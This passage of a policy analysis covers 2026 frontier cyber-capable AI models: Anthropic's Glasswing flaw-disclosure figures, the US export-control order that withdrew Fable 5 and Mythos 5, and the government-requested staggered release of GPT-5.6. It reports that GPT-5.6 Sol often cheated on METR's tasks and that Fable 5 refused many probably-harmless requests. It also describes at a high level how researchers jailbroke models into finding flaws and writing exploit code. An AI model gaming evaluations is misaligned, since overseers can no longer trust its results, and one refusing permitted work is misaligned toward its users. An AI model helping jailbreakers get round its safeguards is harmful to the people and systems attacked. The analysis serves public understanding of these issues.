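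The dashboard total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a repair, even if the maintainer never replied. Garrity emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded that total as 421 in September. Repairs had therefore not stalled, although maintainers had still repaired only about one reported flaw in eight.

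Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the maintainers look worse than they are because most of those candidates had never reached a maintainer. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Cornelißen suggests that this explains the sharp tone but doesn't make the figures wrong.

Anthropic's figures also have limits. It reports that 94.2% of findings were real, but this covers only the 6,376 that outside firms checked, about one in six. That rate also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity's September count. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 did not describe security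 flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to decide on nine.

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of the 93,450 flaws that entered the public catalogue in 2026 up to 9 November, or about 0.5%. Attackers had used two of the 442. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number used would also be low if maintainers repaired flaws before attackers learned of them.

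Some large software makers were also fixing more flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, Microsoft said the number of its new patches would keep growing for some time, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Publicly available models could also find many flaws by then, so Mythos may not account for all the increase.

### The bottleneck

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidate flaws a day. Maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. These averages are rough, partly because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), but the gap is far too large for finding flaws to have been the limiting step.

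The first backlog formed at the checking stage. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many others. Delay at this stage can waste effort, because someone else may find the flaw first. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them.

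The next limit was the maintainers' time. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything. This eased Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the checking to the maintainers. Cornelißen writes that on 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was getting so many reports from all sources. People must now report those flaws in public, which gives up the secrecy that coordinated disclosure depends on.

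Companies repairing their own code moved faster, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the number of open-source repairs on the dashboard after seven months. Anthropic says this is because these customers own their code and didn't have to go through a volunteer. The flaws may also have been easier to fix. Even so, access to the strongest model seems to have mattered less than having staff who could change the code.

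Cornelißen's own small project suggests that better checking helps as well. It sent 15 open-source projects a total of 120 findings, each with evidence the maintainer could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Nobody has shown that this method would work for thousands of findings.

A government that delays a model therefore gains little from the extra weeks unless somebody also pays people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic originally committed far more to use of the model (up to $100 million) than to donations to open-source groups ($4 million). Many partners also use the model to write repairs, but a maintainer still has to review them.

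Models like Mythos also leave users less time to install a fix. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a publicly known Windows flaw. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may speed up fixes, but at the current pace of fixes it could also make more unfixed flaws public.

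### How long the advantage lasted

In April Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the difference is weak evidence that either model is better. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on some of the institute's shorter tasks, though the newer version of Mythos overtook it in May.

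On 7 May OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders. A person familiar with the model called it roughly equal to Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse fewer security tasks, and it was no stronger than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary model refuses to write a working attack on a published flaw. Defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked get a version that will write one, so they can test a repair. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber will also run the attack against a live system the user is authorised to test. From 1 June OpenAI required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use stronger protection against stolen logins.

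The public version of GPT-5.5 still refused dangerous requests, so a rival company's success didn't automatically end the defenders' head start. The head start would have ended in late April for any attacker who could jailbreak GPT-5.5. Attackers who needed an open-weight model probably waited longer. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview in October or November.

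That date is uncertain, because Barry measured a general lag and Mythos may have been an unusually large advance. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that models' cybersecurity abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that pace, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

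The head start therefore lasted between three weeks and about seven months, depending on the attacker. Maintainers had released at most 97 of the open-source repairs on Anthropic's dashboard after three weeks, and about 629 after about seven months.

A leak would have shortened it further. Anthropic's updates of 22 May and 2 June do not discuss whether anyone gained unauthorised access to the model. To protect the findings themselves, Anthropic identifies each flaw in the ledger only by a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details, until the flaw's disclosure period ends. Readers can't work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details they can check that the two match.

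### Should a company choose the defenders?

A company can act quickly. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew it existed, and Anthropic needed no new law or agency to give them access. Anthropic also knew the model well enough to build useful tools around it, which it shared with its partners, including one that maps a large codebase and sorts the findings. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

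However, Anthropic was choosing among its own business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that had to wait. The usual defence is that a repair to Windows or Linux protects everybody who uses it, including a partner's rivals. That is a good reason to include the makers of shared software, but a weaker reason to include a bank, whose repairs to its own systems mostly protect itself and its customers.

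In June, Anthropic gave a criterion for choosing partners, saying that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It kept the new partners' names secret, so outsiders could not check whether they met the criterion. Secrecy may have protected the partners from attackers seeking access to the model through them, but an independent auditor could have examined the list without publishing it.

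Small operators mostly had to wait for access to Mythos. In June, when about 200 organisations had the model, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. OpenAI had opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier security model, to thousands of developers in April, according to Neowin. A small hospital or water company with no programmers would probably benefit more from installing updates promptly and improving login security than from a model that finds flaws.

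Foreign governments had even less say. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and Anthropic argued in its announcement that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The June expansion reached countries friendly to the US, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. None of the countries it lists are in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

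Anthropic had a security reason to be selective, because a government can use such a model to break into other countries' computers. The same concern applies to the US government, which was discussing both the model's offensive and defensive abilities with Anthropic.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually take over this kind of work. In October the company instead moved Glasswing's members into its own Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

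## A government order that withdrew a released model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted version, to members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, a US government order led the company to withdraw both models worldwide. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), officials had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

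### From release to withdrawal

On Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials during a conversation about another subject that his researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Amazon had already informed Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

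Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much warning the company received. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

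| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | – |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes controls and Anthropic suspends both models | 0 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations have Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public | 19 |

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for about 19. News reports vary, putting the length of the episode at two to about three weeks. Some Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access beyond the first approved group.

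### Why everyone lost access

The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction also applied inside the United States, because export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but many of Anthropic's employees are neither.

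Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials intended this result and used export controls to achieve it. The timing supports that reading, since by Anthropic's account officials demanded a complete withdrawal several hours before sending a letter about foreign nationals.

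### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting civilian products and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can do this by issuing public rules or by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now need a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

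Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a department regulation, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

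Lutnick's use of these powers was new in several ways. Commerce had never controlled a model itself, as opposed to its source code or its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Lutnick also applied a regulation about a few countries to foreign nationals from every country.

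The order's legality depends largely on whether someone who prompts the model and gets an answer has received controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they have, because the user never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 BIS itself wrote that potential access to a technology does not amount to its release. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

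The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on many of that model's answers, a technique called distillation. But in a similar case, the regulations do not count showing a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from the program to something like its source code.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers about hacking might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

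On 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. Lawyers who wrote afterwards were more sceptical. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and questioned whether it could survive a free-speech challenge.

No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The government therefore never had to defend its theory, and it can try the same approach again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination ...", S&P Global (2026) reported.

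Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and said that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so BIS can force a model off the market with less outside scrutiny than a request to export one would receive.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Officials feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use Mythos's hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

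Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

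Anthropic says it had set Fable 5 to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The jailbreak unlocked some of these borderline requests. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities, is much more serious, and nobody had found one for Fable 5.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic gave her the report, though, and tested the other models itself. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described the discovery of minor, previously known flaws but did not mention the attack code.

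Even so, Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak. It named the models that could do the same work, while Lutnick gave no technical reason for the restrictions in his letter. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks for the department.

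The government's stronger argument concerns undiscovered jailbreaks. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find a universal one eventually, and Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5. An official who considers even a small chance of losing control of those abilities unacceptable could reasonably want the model withdrawn. Anthropic answers that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so this standard would stop nearly all frontier model releases.

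Anthropic told government officials about the planned release several times, and they raised no objection, according to Axios' source. US and British testers had examined Fable 5 before launch, but no formal procedure for clearing a model existed yet, so "cleared" is too strong in CEPA's description of the model as "reviewed and cleared".

Anthropic objected to an unexplained order with a 90-minute deadline, but it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models. In its statement of 12 June, the company called for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in an essay published days before the order that the government be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

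### The terms of the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without a deal. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei later took a less active part, which reduced friction. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick instead.

Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In April Anthropic had chosen who would get its strongest model first, but the government now had the final say, and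 Lutnick could change the list at any time.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments that he cited:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and address them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

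Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition is so broad that Anthropic could face another order even if it keeps them all.

Anthropic went further in its own post. It promised designated agencies early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. An executive order signed on 2 June had already made early testing voluntary, so Anthropic was still formally free to stop, but it now had reason to fear the consequences.

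The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand a different jailbreak. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak only gave access to routine defensive work, the classifier mostly inconveniences people doing that work.

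Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The initial group did not include OpenAI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*). The scale would score each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they would have had to argue about specific scores.

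### The suspicion of a political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already in a legal fight. The company had refused to drop contract terms that restricted use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but the litigation was still going on in June.

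Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, celebrated the export controls, writing that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. Officials left GPT-5.5 on the market, although in Anthropic's tests it could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. One official said the order was specific to Anthropic's response and unlikely to be extended to other companies, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

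Officials also appear to have had a security concern before the jailbreak. The administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

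Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The Post's story does make Amazon's warning look less decisive. Even if the story is accurate, worries about foreign recipients of Mythos 5 better justify restricting that model than withdrawing Fable 5 from Americans.

Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, which suggests that they weren't only trying to punish Anthropic. But they made this request before OpenAI released the model, whereas Anthropic had already released its models when officials gave it an order that carried criminal penalties.

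The order most likely arose from a real security concern made worse by a bad relationship between officials and Anthropic. Officials' complaint about a "lack of seriousness" implies that Anthropic's attitude influenced the decision, even if nobody was seeking revenge. The order ended after Anthropic made changes, which fits either a security purpose or an attempt to force the company to cooperate. Publishing the reasons on 12 June would have helped outsiders tell which it was.

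### Costs to customers and defenders

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The disruption was worse for companies whose software automatically used the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check all their internal tools for this. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, though a company suing over its losses has reason to overstate them.

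Defenders lost access to Mythos 5, a tool made for them. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reported that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose access to the model. An official said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing and could no longer do so. The agency may still have had earlier versions under other arrangements.

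This loss undercut one of the government's reasons for the order. An official had told Axios that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. But between 12 and 26 June the order also kept Mythos 5 from defenders, so they could not use it to get a head start. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 security leaders, including Bruce Schneier and the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked the White House in an open letter to lift the controls.

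Trust in American models may take longer to recover. Kahn writes that potential customers, especially in Europe, realised they needed a fallback, and that more US companies began discussing open-weight models. The most capable of those were Chinese. If customers switch to them, the US government will have less control over advanced AI abroad.

Some European lawmakers called American power over these models a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects that description, arguing that the order may have responded to a legitimate security concern and was not a deliberate move against allies. But a European hospital or bank that relies on such a model would face the same interruption whatever Washington intended.

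Anthropic now warns investors in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that government actions could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much business Anthropic lost.

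## A release staggered at the government's request: GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 organisations on 26 June 2026 and released it to everyone 13 days later. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had received no legal order, but it agreed to the request while objecting in public.

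### The request and the preview

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had been showing them to officials for about a month, including at meetings between Sam Altman and the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20.

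Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the national cyber director's office, made the request. On 24 June Altman also spoke to Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. That same day, Altman told his staff about the limited release. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as The Information first reported.

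OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. In *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, executives told WIRED that OpenAI sent officials a list of names and got feedback, but said they couldn't share how officials assessed the names. These accounts are consistent if the feedback could include a refusal. But neither side published the list or the criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether the first recipients were defenders of important systems or large customers. The only access route that leaked was commercial. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that partners could get the model through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models.

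On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. OpenAI announced that night that it would release all three models to the public on 9 July, and it immediately began expanding the preview worldwide, 9to5Mac reported.

### The reasons on each side

Axios' source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to know that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) adds that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

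Test results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published on 9 July, partly support that comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sol completed The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, in seven of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had completed it in two, and the newer version of Mythos Preview in six. The security firm Irregular found a smaller advance, rating Sol as equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger at attacking software. On its hardest set of problems, which involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205.

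The case for holding back Luna was weaker. The restrictions covered all three versions, but Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own hacking exercises, and GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April. Officials may have wanted to check that result for themselves. If it was right, the restrictions kept the public from using a cheap model that was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI argued that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It still agreed to the request, calling this "the strongest path to broader availability" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

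The point about defenders matters most, because delays are usually justified as a way to help them. OpenAI judged Sol to be better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, which suggests that a wide release would help defenders more than attackers. But that conclusion depends partly on safeguards that could stop attackers from using the model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI also planned to reserve those abilities for vetted users even after the general release, so defenders outside its trusted programme lost less from the wait than the objection implies.

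OpenAI also had a reason of its own for a phased release. In the same announcement, it wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model. It objected mainly to the government's role in choosing the customers.

### What the 13 days achieved

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI does not appear to have published any results, though it does publish them for other models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, came out the day before GPT-5.6's release. A full report on GPT-5.6 might have helped attackers, but CAISI could have published what it tested for and what result would have justified a longer delay.

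More is known about the British tests. In every round, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, and reported them to OpenAI, which worked to block each one before the launch. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. The institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, such as the exact wording of the rules and a live view of how OpenAI's filters classified each attempt.

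OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, has no section on those jailbreak tests. OpenAI did not give dates for the rounds, so some may have preceded the preview, in which case they would have happened without the government's request.

The same doubt applies to the private testing. Four firms had been looking for jailbreaks since 3 June, three weeks before the preview, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company planned two more weeks of human testing during the preview. The delay gave the testers more time before the public had access, but OpenAI has not said which problems they found in those two weeks.

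METR (2026) published its evaluation on the day the preview began. A better test would have helped the evaluation more than a longer one. METR estimates the length, in hours of human work, of the software tasks a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of its estimates a robust measurement.

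OpenAI probably tightened its safeguards during the preview. In July it described a "more conservative approach" that blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as the safeguards on previous models, and its June summary had no such claim. But the comparison is with previous models, so it does not reveal how much changed between June and July. Both system cards also report how much dangerous cybersecurity material OpenAI's monitoring system caught in a set of difficult examples:

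| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| The model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |

Differences this small may be noise, and they don't indicate a large improvement. OpenAI's best-documented repair was to a universal jailbreak that its automated search found, which succeeded 10% of the time. New safeguards cut that rate to zero. Both cards include this result, so OpenAI had finished the work before the preview started.

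There is no published evidence that the first partners repaired anything. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released a count of the flaws the partners found or fixed with GPT-5.6, and there is no public dashboard like Anthropic's. Even a well-run effort would have had only 13 days. Open-source maintainers fixed about three a day of the flaws Anthropic reported, which would come to about 40 in that time. But officials had asked for time to check the model, so a lack of repairs doesn't mean the delay failed to serve its purpose.

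The standard the model had to meet is less clear. In June officials forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. In July they supported the release of GPT-5.6, although British testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. OpenAI had at least tried to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, whereas officials accused Anthropic of refusing to fix its problem. US officials may also not have known about the British results. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies faced the same one.

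### Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, another leading model, was late in the same weeks. Google had expected to launch it in June but had set no new date by mid-July, according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the delay to work on the model's abilities, especially in coding.

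*Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) describes coding as only part of the cause of the delay. Google also told Bloomberg that it was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". This engagement may have been routine. Google was one of five companies that already gave the government early access to models before the June executive order, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

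No reliable report says that officials asked Google to wait, and the coding problems explain the delay well enough. Google apparently had no finished model for officials to hold back, so the case is not evidence that the government treated it more leniently than OpenAI. But it does illustrate how a company with a commercial excuse for being late could keep an informal request quiet. The public learned about the request to OpenAI from a leaked memo.

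### When a request becomes pressure

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. After Axios reported the green light, a White House official disputed the term "green light", saying, "No such permission is required or granted." By this account, companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing.

Many observers thought otherwise. The Decoder described the delay in a headline as "forced by the U.S. government". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Fortune that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had earlier called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Some critics want the government to have more power over AI. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns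 for AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models, but that its handling of Fable 5 had been "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

As the White House official said, the executive order did not oblige OpenAI to get permission. But a request is voluntary in practice only if a company can refuse it without ending up worse off than if officials had never asked, and OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could. Lutnick had used export controls against OpenAI's main rival 12 days before he spoke to Altman. Fable 5 was still offline, and officials thought GPT-5.6 was about as capable as the models they had restricted.

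Such an incentive can be strong even without an explicit threat. Suppose a company would lose 14 days of full sales by agreeing, roughly what Altman expected, and 56 days under an order. If it cares only about lost days, it should agree whenever it thinks refusing has more than a 25% chance (14/56) of leading to an order. If an order would last only 19 days, as the suspension of Fable 5 eventually did, the threshold rises to about 74%. On 26 June, nobody outside the government could know how long an order would last. The possibility of criminal penalties, which Lutnick had raised in his letter to Anthropic, would make a company more willing to agree.

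The order to Anthropic can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. No report describes a threat to OpenAI, and the company was already working with officials on the release when Anthropic withdrew its models. It also had a reason to help, because it hoped to influence the rules for later releases. But the order may well explain why OpenAI accepted terms it had not expected, including approval of each customer, while telling the public that they were a bad idea. On balance, the request put pressure on OpenAI, whether or not officials intended it to.

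An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited legal powers that lawyers could dispute and a customer could sue over. OpenAI's would-be customers had no comparable document to contest, and a company that disagreed with officials about a name on the list could not formally appeal. It was also unclear who was in charge, since the White House made the request and the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

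Officials could have reduced the pressure on OpenAI by putting the request in writing, with a reason, an end date and a promise not to penalise a refusal. The White House eventually said the decision belonged to the company, but only after OpenAI had waited and the tests were over. Saying so on 25 June would have given OpenAI a firmer basis for refusing.

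## The US order on early government access and its unpublished framework

US officials were already testing some frontier models before the disputes of June 2026. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after public release. CAISI, a centre within NIST, now runs these tests. In early May 2026 many other leading developers made similar voluntary arrangements, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida.

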